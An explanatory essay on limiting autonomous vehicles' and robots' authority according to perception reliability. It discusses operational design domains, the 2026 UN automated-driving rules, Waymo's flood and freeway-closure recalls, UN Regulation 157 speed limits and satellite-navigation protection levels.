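# Limiting what an AI system may do according to how reliably it perceives

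## The basic idea and the argument for it

An autonomous system such as a driverless car or a delivery robot chooses its actions based on a computed picture of its surroundings, which is more accurate at some times than at others. A camera system that finds most pedestrians at noon may miss many of them after dark. One response is to restrict what the system may do when it perceives badly and allow it to do more when it perceives well. Carmakers, armed forces and machine-learning researchers have each worked out a version of this rule. The versions differ in what triggers the restriction, but they can be described in the same terms and rest on much the same argument.

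### A delivery robot in fog

Starship's small delivery robots travel at about 6.4 km/h and make more than 140,000 road crossings a day, according to the company's help pages. According to its *Robots and road users* (2022), the robots cross only at places on a map that staff prepare in advance, detect moving objects up to 90 metres away, and wait or back out of the crossing when a vehicle comes near.

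A delivery robot needs about four seconds to cross a street seven metres wide. A car at 50 km/h takes six and a half seconds to cover 90 metres, so if the robot can detect cars up to that distance and finds none, it has time to cross. In fog, its sensors might detect cars only within 40 metres. A car at that distance would arrive in under three seconds, while the robot was still in the road. Crossing has become dangerous even though the robot's motors, map and delivery instructions haven't changed.

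Perception means sensing plus the inference that turns sensor data into claims about the world, such as "no vehicle is approaching". Perception reliability is how often those claims are correct in a given context. A context is a set of conditions across which reliability stays roughly constant. A robot's action authority is the set of actions it may take without further permission, together with limits such as its top speed. A gate is a rule that permits, limits or blocks an action according to a signal about perception reliability. If a gate blocks the robot from crossing a road, the robot uses a fallback, such as waiting at the kerb or calling a remote operator.

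Everyday words for weather are often too coarse to define a context. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera-based object detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on real scenes of fog, rain, snow and night. On a standard accuracy score, the detectors lost at most 3% in fog and between 50 and 63% at night. In fog, accuracy on pedestrians alone fell by 9 to 13%, a larger loss than the overall score showed. Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, found a far steeper decline when they added artificial fog to street images from the driverless-car company Waymo. Their detector, trained only on clear images, found 36% of the objects without fog, 28% in light fog, 20% in moderate fog, 12% in heavy fog and 8% in very heavy fog. The artificial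 fog may be harsher than the fog in the real photographs, but "fog" still covers several contexts, and the boundaries between them have to be measured.

A system's description of its situation can also leave out relevant context. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical campus delivery robot that must ask a person before using a crosswalk. The robot's model of a crosswalk includes only the number of vehicles nearby, but the person also considers visibility, time of day and weather. Because the robot doesn't record these other factors, the person's approvals look random in its data.

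The system's authority is set separately for each action. Serve Robotics, which has over 2,000 pavement robots, describes in its 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) remote supervisors who assist where necessary, for example at intersection crossings. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) formalises the idea with an "autonomy profile", a function κ(s, a) that returns the permitted levels of autonomy for action a in situation s. The paper uses four levels: a person performs the action, the robot asks for approval first, the robot acts under live supervision, or the robot acts alone. For the robot at the kerb, κ(clear day, cross) might contain all four levels and κ(dense fog, cross) only the two most restrictive, while κ(dense fog, wait) still contains all four.

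### What a gate responds to

The simplest gate responds to conditions declared before deployment. For example, a rule might stop the robot from crossing roads while the weather service reports visibility below 200 metres. The robot would then stay on its side of the street until the report changes, even if its radar is tracking every car. In driving automation, the conditions under which a system is meant to work are called its operational design domain (ODD). A declared rule is easy to inspect and to test against, but it covers only the conditions its writers thought of.

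A gate can instead follow a continuous measurement of sensing quality, whatever causes it to change. The robot could track how far away it can still detect lamp posts whose positions are on its map. With a range of 90 metres, it could cross the road anywhere the map allows. With 40 metres, it could cross only where traffic is slow, and with 20 metres it would stay on the pavement. Mud on the lens on a sunny day would trigger the same limits as fog, which would not happen under a rule based on weather. However, this range may be a poor guide to how well the robot detects the objects that matter. It can still detect lamp posts in some conditions where it would miss a grey car.

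The third kind of gate depends on how strong the evidence is for one particular decision. The robot may cross if it has strong enough evidence that no vehicle will arrive at that kerb in the next four seconds. Fog matters only if it weakens that evidence. The robot might cross in fog because radar and cameras agree that a stopped bus is blocking the lane, but refuse on a clear afternoon because a parked van hides the bend. Starship publishes a rule of this type for its robots: "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." Rules of engagement apply the same idea when they require positive identification (PID) of a target before an attack. So does selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer on inputs where it is likely to be wrong.

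An evidence gate is unsafe if it treats a lack of detections as evidence that nothing is there. Object detectors attach a confidence score to each object they find, so an object they miss has no score. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) notes that "a miss leaves no trace at run time". A robot that crosses whenever it has detected no car will therefore cross most freely when it is nearly blind. The gate must require positive evidence that the road is empty, such as a clear sensor view of the whole stretch from which a car could come.

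A real machine can combine these gates, as Starship's does when it crosses only at mapped places and also holds back when unsure. Kläs and Vollmer's "onion shell" model of uncertainty makes similar distinctions. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) applies it to traffic-sign recognition. It distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: use of a model outside its intended scope (which a GPS position can help reveal), poor input, and the limits of the model itself. The third source matches an evidence gate only imperfectly, because engineers estimate a model's limits by testing it beforehand, whereas the gate needs a judgement about the case at hand.

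### Reliability and confidence

A system's reliability is how often it is right in a given context. Nobody can measure this while the robot is running, because that requires knowing what was really in front of it. The system's reported confidence in its own claims is available at every moment, so designers like to use it to decide when the robot may act alone. In the standard arrangement, called confidence-gated autonomy, the system computes an uncertainty score u(x) for its input x, acts alone if u(x) is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise hands over to a fallback (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, 2026). This works only to the extent that the score rises and falls with the chance of error.

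A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to its accuracy when it meets something it was not trained on. Gaus and colleagues trained a model to recognise human activities, leaving some kinds out of the training, and then tested it on those. On one dataset, its average confidence was 74% for the kinds it had never seen and 66% for those it knew. They suggest that the new activities may have resembled familiar ones closely enough for the model to confidently give them the wrong label.

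A subtler gap appears in the night-time results of Mahin and colleagues. They measured calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, and for three detectors of the widely used YOLO family the average gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition. By that test the confidence scores were as honest at night as by day. Yet one of the three, YOLO11m, found 55% of pedestrians in clear daytime scenes and only 36% at night. The share of its pedestrian detections that were correct hardly moved, from 75 to 74%. Calibration of this kind covers the detections a model makes, so the extra missed pedestrians did not count against it. (DETR, a detector of a different design, was badly calibrated by day, with a gap of 0.44, and worse at night, with 0.58.)

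The same confidence threshold can also correspond to different levels of reliability in different contexts. Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold so that a detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36% at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to get back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. With that many false alarms, a robot that waits for every vehicle it detects would hardly ever cross the road.

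### Narrowing authority and withdrawing it

A gate can narrow a system's authority without withdrawing it entirely. If the robot can see only 40 metres, it cannot safely cross a street where cars do 50 km/h, but a car at 30 km/h takes almost five seconds to cover that distance, which is just enough for a four-second crossing. The gate could therefore narrow the robot's authority by letting it cross slow streets but not fast ones. Sending it to the kerb to wait for an operator at every street would withdraw its authority to cross.

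*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes Colwell and colleagues' idea of a restricted operational domain, a smaller set of conditions in which a vehicle with a degraded subsystem may keep driving and perhaps finish its trip. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) use the example of a vehicle that follows another and estimates how much grip the other's tyres have. If the estimate is too low, the vehicle ahead can brake harder than expected, and the gap is too short. One design discards the estimate once its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold and assumes the most grip possible. Another widens the safety margin as uncertainty grows. Groß and colleagues also let the acceptable uncertainty depend on how severe a collision would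 be, since one at walking pace does less harm than one at high speed.

Two companies restricted their delivery robots in different ways after two accidents in Chicago in March 2026. Within three days, robots from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics drove into the glass of bus shelters. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. Coco banned one action altogether, telling its remote operators never to take a robot through a shelter, "regardless of perceived visibility". The ban therefore doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how well the robot can see.

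### The argument in five premises

The case for gating is that it keeps most of the benefit of autonomy and removes much of the harm, because the system stops acting alone where it would most often be wrong. That conclusion needs five things to be true:

1. Reliability varies enough between contexts to matter.
2. The system can tell in time when its reliability is low.
3. A less dangerous action remains available.
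4. Whoever receives a deferred decision can handle it.
5. The signal that drives the gate cannot easily be gamed.

Safety engineers already ask for part of this list. In *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for carmakers, Hawkins says a manufacturer should show that the vehicle is safe within its declared conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or returns control to a driver.

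Whether error rates vary enough between contexts to justify gating depends on how much harm errors and delays do. Suppose one wrong crossing does as much harm as 10,000 needless waits. The robot should then cross when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 10,000 and wait when it is above. Gating is better than a single rule for all conditions only when some contexts fall below this threshold and others fall above it. If they all fall below, gating only adds delay, and if they all fall above, the robot should not be crossing roads even on a clear day. A rise in errors from one in ten million to one in a million would not be enough, because both rates are below the threshold.

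If the system cannot tell when its reliability is low, the gate will not restrict it when it should, and people who trust the gate may be worse off than people who know they have none. The system must also notice the problem in time, because a warning two seconds into a four-second crossing comes late. The Serve crash is an example of this kind of failure. The company uses several sensors so that if one fails, the others catch it, but its chief executive said that three failed at once. Declared rules depend less on the robot's assessment of itself, since a weather report can come from outside it. But someone must have foreseen the danger, and clean glass in dull light is easy to overlook.

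The argument assumes that a less dangerous action is available. That is plausible at the kerb, but much less so in the middle of the road, where standing still may be the worst option. If nothing safer is available, taking away the system's authority replaces one hazard with another. The gate would then have to close earlier, while waiting is still possible, and would block crossings that might have gone well. In a simulation by Gaus and colleagues, changing the fallback from waiting safely to driving straight on raised collisions substantially.

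When the fallback is to pass the decision to a person or another system, gating reduces errors only if the receiver is more reliable than the robot in the contexts that trigger deferral. A remote operator was already involved in the Coco crash and, according to the company, chose to steer through the shelter in light that made the glass hard to detect. If the receiver is worse than the robot, perhaps because the request arrives with two seconds left to act and a picture from the same fogged camera, gating does more harm than letting the robot proceed.

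People, unlike fog, can adapt their behavior to the gate. A thief who wants the robot to stop might dazzle its cameras to lower its confidence, and someone who wants it to drive on might arrange a scene that keeps confidence high. The operator also has a motive to loosen the threshold if it earns money per delivery. If the signal is easy to manipulate, error rates from ordinary testing are no longer a reliable guide to error rates in use, because whoever controls the signal can choose the cases where it is wrong. A rule tied to an outside weather report is harder for a passer-by to influence, though the company that writes the rule still decides how thick the fog must be before the limit applies.

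## Operating conditions fixed in advance

Before putting a vehicle into service, carmakers decide where and when it may drive itself. They might permit mapped city streets in light rain and rule out snow and freeways. The vehicle may drive itself only under the permitted conditions, which are called its operational design domain (ODD).

### What an ODD is

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation by the engineering body SAE International. DGITM (2022), a French transport ministry paper, quotes it as "operating conditions under which an ADS is designed to function". An ADS, or automated driving system, performs the whole task of driving while it is switched on. The restrictions can concern weather, place, time of day, traffic or road characteristics. Each feature of an ADS has its own ODD, so a car that can drive itself on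 motorways and park itself has two.

A vehicle's operational domain is the set of conditions it actually meets. If a robotaxi designed for light rain runs into a cloudburst, its operational domain moves outside its operational design domain (ODD), which has not changed.

SAE defines a system's operational design domain (ODD) by the conditions its designers intended it to handle. The British standards body BSI defines the ODD more strictly, as the environment in which the system "can perform the dynamic driving task (DDT) safely". Suppose a maker permits its car to drive on wet nights, and on one such night the car repeatedly misses pedestrians. By SAE's definition the car was inside its ODD and performed badly, whereas by BSI's the maker drew the ODD wrongly. An ODD can limit a system's authority according to how reliably it perceives only if the system can drive safely throughout the ODD,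 and the maker needs test results to show that it can.

### Writing the conditions down

ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying operational design domains, arranges operating conditions in a hierarchy with three top-level categories: scenery (such as road type and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). Each category divides into narrower attributes, such as rainfall rate in millimetres per hour for weather. According to iTeh's catalogue entry for the standard, *Road Vehicles*, it applies mainly to automation Levels 3 and 4, because a Level 5 system could by definition drive everywhere.

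Part of the ODD for an imaginary robotaxi might look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted values | Source of the current value |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Mapped city streets, no freeways | Map and position |
| Speed limit | Up to 65 km/h | Map |
| Rainfall | Up to 8 mm per hour | Weather service, rain sensor |
| Visibility | At least 200 m | Weather stations, cameras |
| Light | Daylight or street lighting | Clock, map, cameras |
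| Roadworks | None in the vehicle's lane | City notices, cameras |

Let Aᵢ be the set of permitted values for attribute i, and let c(t) = (c₁(t), …, cₙ(t)) be the list of conditions at time t. In the simplest case, the ODD is the product D = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ, and the vehicle is inside it when c(t) ∈ D, which means that every attribute has a permitted value.

A plain product cannot express limits on combinations. A carmaker that accepts rain by day and dry nights, but not rain at night, has to exclude that last combination from D with an extra rule. The research group WMG asked in April 2026 for UN guidance to recognise dependencies between attribute values as well as between attributes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Six attributes with four possible values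 each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and a maker that tests each attribute separately will permit many combinations it has never tried.

ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, has proposed OpenODD, a format that would let software read such a description. A simulator could then use the same file as the car. The proposal is also meant to inform users of what the system can and cannot do so that they don't misuse it.

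### Checking the conditions during a trip

A written operational design domain (ODD) has no effect until the vehicle, or the company running it, compares it with current conditions. The first step is to estimate the current value of each attribute. Road type is easy because the vehicle knows its position and has a map. Rainfall readings may come from a weather service several kilometres away or from a windscreen sensor, and the two can disagree. Roadworks that began an hour ago may not be on any map, so the vehicle has to recognise them with its own cameras.

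It then compares the estimates with the permitted values. Waiting until a value crosses the boundary would be too late, because the vehicle needs time to hand over or stop. The check therefore needs a margin. Let v_min be the lowest permitted visibility, e the largest likely error in the estimate, r the fastest rate at which visibility is likely to fall and T the time needed to stop driving safely. The vehicle should begin to leave its ODD when its estimate drops below

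v_min + e + rT.

Suppose a car's automated driving system requires at least 200 metres of visibility. If its visibility estimate can be wrong by 30 metres, visibility falls by 5 metres per second as the car enters a fog bank, and handing over takes 10 seconds, the system should begin the handover when its estimate drops to 200 + 30 + (5 × 10) = 280 metres. A higher threshold for resuming, perhaps 320 metres, helps keep the system from switching on and off repeatedly in patchy fog.

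The appropriate margin depends on how the car reaches the boundary of its ODD. CEDR, the association of European road directors, distinguishes planned from unplanned departures, and fixed locations from variable ones. The end of a motorway is a planned departure at a fixed location. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 305 metres in a 10-second handover period. If nobody takes over, it needs about another 235 metres to brake gently to a halt at 2 metres per second squared. It should therefore start the handover at least 540 metres before the motorway ends. In a sudden hailstorm, the car has no advance warning and can use only the margin it was already keeping.

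Small gaps in this monitoring can cause a large share of serious errors. Suppose that dense fog, which the ODD forbids, covers 1% of the hours in which a fleet would otherwise drive, and that the monitor misses it one time in ten. The fleet then drives in dense fog for about 0.1% of its hours. If serious errors are 1,000 times as frequent in dense fog, those hours produce about as many serious errors as all the permitted driving.

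### Who responds at the boundary

SAE's levels of automation differ mainly in what the human must do. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a person supervises it constantly and remains the driver. UN rules on driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, state that such a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions". The driver must notice when the car is outside its limits and act without being prompted. Some Tesla crashes in glare and fog raised the question of how well drivers do this.

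A Level 3 system does all the driving within its ODD, and the person may look away from the road. When the car approaches the ODD's boundary, the system prompts that person, called the fallback-ready user, to take over. If the user fails to do so, China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires the system to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

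At Level 4, no passenger has to be ready to drive. The system itself must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a discussion draft, defines as "a stable, stopped condition". In a robotaxi fleet, the company usually helps monitor conditions. Its control centre can follow a storm on radar, which gives far more warning than a car's own sensors could, and call cars in before any of them reaches heavy rain.

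### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation, known as WP.29, approved two parallel texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States and China. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, Japan and the EU, voted for the global regulation, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

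Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified members of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The rules can therefore take effect on about 30 January 2027 at the earliest, not in about a month as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted. Members can also opt out individually.

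The global regulation entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote, but it doesn't bind carmakers directly. Each signatory is expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The EU has its own rules in force for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

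Both UN texts define the ODD much as SAE does and apply it to a single feature of the driving system. They treat the ODD's description as part of the safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on this argument, audits of the company's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The manufacturer therefore sets much of the boundary, such as how much rain the system may drive in, and has to defend its choices.

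GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises draft guidance on how the regulations apply when a company expands into a new city. The company may not need to change its operational design domain (ODD) if the city falls within the existing limits and the company has considered local conditions, but different traffic laws or driving behaviour call for separate treatment. Approval for "city streets" in Phoenix does not show that a robotaxi can perceive Boston's streets reliably.

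The rules are less settled on what happens when a vehicle reaches its limits. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper that listed leaving the operational design domain (ODD) among the reasons for seeking a minimal risk condition, alongside collisions, faults and failed handovers. It also raised questions about what the system should record after leaving the ODD and whether the feature should then be disabled. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. They proposed that a car with too little time for a handover should go straight to a minimal risk condition. Another British paper identified requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists all these papers. A working group will take up such questions in a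 second phase that runs to 2028 or later.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

Two groups of incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis in 2026 tested the operational design domain (ODD) in practice. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes the defect as a tendency on higher-speed roads to "slow but not stop" at such water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

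The car perceived that the water might be deep, but it slowed down when it should have stopped. Waymo could have fixed this by requiring a car to stop unless the evidence gave it good reason to believe that the water was shallow. Its first remedy was instead to narrow the ODD. On the same day, it used weather limits and changes to the cars' maps to exclude further conditions in which a car would be more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road.

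An advantage of declared limits is that Waymo could apply them to its whole fleet within hours, without first training the software to judge water depth. The drawback is that the cars also avoid roads that turn out to be dry. TTNews quotes Waymo as saying it was also working on "additional software safeguards." Waymo told NHTSA in May that it was still developing the final remedy, and it has apparently not filed one since.

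Floods stopped Waymo's cars again on 18 November, this time in San Francisco. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. One blocked the junction of Oak and Cole Streets and another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard. According to The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm beforehand and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. The smaller fleet left fewer cars exposed, but some of those still driving reached the water before Waymo withdrew them.

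A weather limit is a crude guide to flooding because the danger to a car depends on the depth of water at a particular junction, which varies with slope and drains as well as rain. Waymo can lower its rain limit until its cars rarely encounter floods, but it will then suspend service on many days when the streets are passable.

### Closed freeway lanes

In the second group of incidents, the car itself had to detect the relevant attribute. In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the cars could enter a closed zone "and continue driving at speed".

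Waymo could have ruled out only freeways with active construction. But that limit would have required the cars to detect construction as they approached it, and they had just failed to do so in some cases. Excluding all freeway driving relies on the map instead, from which a car can almost always determine whether it is on a freeway. The broader limit is therefore more dependable but more wasteful. If one freeway trip in 500 met a closure, Waymo would give up 499 harmless trips to prevent one dangerous one.

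The planned permanent fix was better perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists software to avoid entering construction zones and to detect when a car is already in one, along with new operating procedures. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police who were running a traffic break, a moving roadblock that slows all lanes. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

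California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not cover. Potter reports that Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to California's freeways.

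Later that month Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo was still developing its remedy for closed lanes, while an update for hand signals may already have reached the cars (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

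The return to freeways in the summer or autumn widened the ODD, and the November incidents suggest that it came too early. They don't show that the June software was useless, since nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly. A regulator deciding whether to lift the ban needs that figure as well as the number of incursions to distinguish a car that fails at one closure in ten from one that fails at one in ten thousand.

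### Permitted conditions with poor sensing

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the world around a vehicle, not how well the vehicle perceives it, so even a perfect reading of the weather and road would not reveal poor perception. For example, two identical robotaxis may be driving on the same street in the same drizzle, one with clean lenses and the other just sprayed with dirty water by a passing lorry. Both are inside their ODD and are allowed to do the same things, although the sprayed one may be missing half the pedestrians.

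J3016 treats system failure and leaving the ODD as separate reasons for fallback, and the British paper on minimal risk conditions also lists faults and ODD exits separately. A camera that sends slightly blurred images is harder to classify than one that stops sending images, which is plainly a fault. Because the blurred camera is still working and the weather is still permitted, neither rule requires the car to slow down.

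A carmaker could add "sensors clean and working" to the list of permitted conditions. The list would then cover dirty or faulty sensors, but the car would have to measure the state of its own sensors, and the maker would have to decide how much dirt is too much. If the maker set a single threshold, the car could keep its full authority up to that threshold and lose all of it just beyond.

Weather categories can hide similar differences. An ODD that permits fog would give the car the same authority in light fog as in very heavy fog, where Chaar and Weidl's detector found far fewer objects. Splitting fog into bands of visibility helps, but the right bands depend on the sensors. A car with good radar might need only 100 metres of visibility, while a car with only cameras might need 300. A new camera or a software update can also change how much visibility the car needs, so the maker has to repeat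 its tests or keep a limit that may no longer fit the car.

A maker can allow for differences in how well its cars sense by setting the operational design domain (ODD) for the worst sensing it expects, with dirty lenses and ageing cameras in every permitted kind of weather. Cars with better sensing then spend much of their time under limits stricter than they need. A speed limit tied to how far each car's sensors can detect at that moment would slow only the cars whose range was reduced, for example by a dirty lens.

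## Limits that tighten as measured sensing gets worse

A car whose sensors reach only half as far as usual can often carry on safely at a lower speed. Under graded authority, a system measures some quality of its sensing, q, while it is running, and a rule L(q) converts the measurement into a limit on what it may do. As q falls, the limit tightens, either smoothly or in steps. Unlike the boundary of an operational design domain (ODD), such a rule can reduce authority gradually, but its designer has to work out how far to tighten the limit for each loss of sensing, which takes only a short calculation for a moving vehicle.

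### From detection range to top speed

Suppose a car travelling at speed v detects a broken-down lorry at distance R, the limit of its detection range. It needs a reaction time t to recognise the lorry and apply the brakes, and in that time it covers a distance vt. It then slows at a constant deceleration a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The car can stop in time only if

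vt + v²/(2a) ≤ R.

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = −at + √(a²t² + 2aR).

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes firmly, at 5 m/s², can travel at up to 22.1 m/s (about 80 km/h) and still stop within a detection range of 60 metres. If the range falls to 30 metres, the maximum speed falls to 15 m/s (54 km/h), at which the car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 22.5 metres while they do. Halving the range reduces the maximum speed by only about a third because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

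The permitted speed depends on tyre grip as well as sensing range. With 60 metres of range, a car may do 63 km/h on a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², and 38 km/h on ice where it can manage 1 m/s². When UN negotiators were discussing faster automated driving in February 2021, a French delegate pointed out that braking performance changes over a car's life because owners replace their tyres and fit winter ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

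The rule also assumes that the detection range shrinks slowly enough for the car to adjust its speed in time. At 90 km/h, gentle braking at 2 m/s² is enough if the range shrinks by no more than 11 metres per second. A fog bank can shrink it faster. If a car doing 130 km/h suddenly finds its range cut from 150 metres to 60, it needs about 81 metres of firm braking to slow to the new limit of 80 km/h. Throughout that distance it is driving too fast for its detection range, and only an earlier warning could have prevented this.

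### Detection range in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns this reasoning into law for automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive a car for long periods without the driver's input on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

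The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the sensors can reliably recognise a target, allowing for wear over the system's lifetime. The declared range determines the top speed that the manufacturer may specify for good conditions. The regulation bases its minimum ranges on braking at 5 m/s², so they can be set beside the stopping distances from the formula above:

| Specified top speed | Minimum forward detection range | Stopping distance with t = 0.5 s |
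|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 36 m |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 48 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 91 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 128 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 148 m |

At 70 km/h and above, assuming a reaction time of half a second reproduces the regulation's figures to within 3 metres. The requirement at 60 km/h allows a reaction time of just over a second. In track tests, an independent testing body checks that the car detects a road user at least as far away as the manufacturer declared.

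On the road, the system must also set a "maximum operational speed" according to the current state of its sensors and surroundings. It must adapt this speed to its actual detection range and braking ability, so that it can always stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. If spray cut the range of a 130 km/h system from 150 metres to 75, the table of minimum ranges would imply a limit of 90 km/h. The regulation leaves the method to the manufacturer, who must demonstrate it to the testing body. When conditions shorten the range, a system may also stay off or hand control back to the driver.

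Measuring the actual range is harder than applying the limit. The regulation requires the system to check itself continuously, for example by confirming that it has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance since the car started. Such a detection is useful evidence that the sensor has not failed or become badly misaligned. But detecting a lorry at 150 metres is weak evidence that the car would detect a motorcycle there, and a detection made before fog formed is no evidence of the range in fog. On an empty road there may be nothing 150 metres away to detect, and the car then cannot easily tell a clear road from a short sensing range.

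The regulation's rule for changing lanes addresses this ambiguity. If the system detects no vehicle behind it in the next lane, it must assume that one is approaching at the edge of its actual rearward range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The car may change lanes only if this assumed vehicle, braking at no more than 3 m/s², could keep a gap of at least the distance the car travels in one second.

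If the car's speed is v and the imagined vehicle's is w, and the latter starts braking 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, the rearward range must be at least

0.4(w − v) + (w − v)²/(2 × 3) + v × 1.

A car doing 100 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit must be able to sense about 81 metres behind it to change lanes. If dirt cuts that range to 60 metres, the car has to stay in its lane but may continue its journey. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an amendment adopted in 2025 goes further and allows regular lane changes only on roads where the system can judge how fast another vehicle is approaching and respond to it.

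### Protection levels in satellite navigation

Aircraft that navigate by satellite have used a graded rule for years. A receiver cannot compare its calculated position with its true position in flight, so it computes a protection level, a distance that its position error should almost never exceed. Each flight operation has an alert limit, the largest position error it can tolerate. The aircraft may carry out the operation only while the protection level is below that limit.

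In Europe, a service called EGNOS supplies the information that receivers need for this. Its ground stations sit at precisely known locations, so they can measure the errors in GPS signals. EGNOS broadcasts corrections, along with estimates of the error that remains. The receiver combines these estimates with the positions of the satellites to calculate a standard deviation, σ, for its vertical error. On approaches with vertical guidance, it multiplies σ by 5.33 to get the vertical protection level. If errors follow a normal distribution, they exceed that level about once in ten million cases.

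The *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), published by the EU's space agency, EUSPA, lists the alert limits set by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body. In a non-precision approach, satellites guide the aircraft only horizontally, and the horizontal alert limit is 556 metres. An APV-I approach adds vertical guidance and has limits of 40 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically. A Category I precision approach, which brings the aircraft lower before the pilot must see the runway, has the same horizontal limit as APV-I but a vertical limit between 10 and 35 metres.

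Suppose an aircraft's horizontal protection level is well below 40 metres and the vertical limit for its precision approach is 35 metres. With σ at 6 metres, the vertical protection level is 32 metres and the precision approach is available. If a satellite drops below the horizon and σ rises to 8 metres, the protection level becomes 43 metres. The crew must give up the precision approach but can still fly the less demanding APV-I approach. If σ reaches 10 metres, the protection level of 53 metres rules out APV-I as well, but the crew can still fly the non-precision approach, which is the least demanding of the three.

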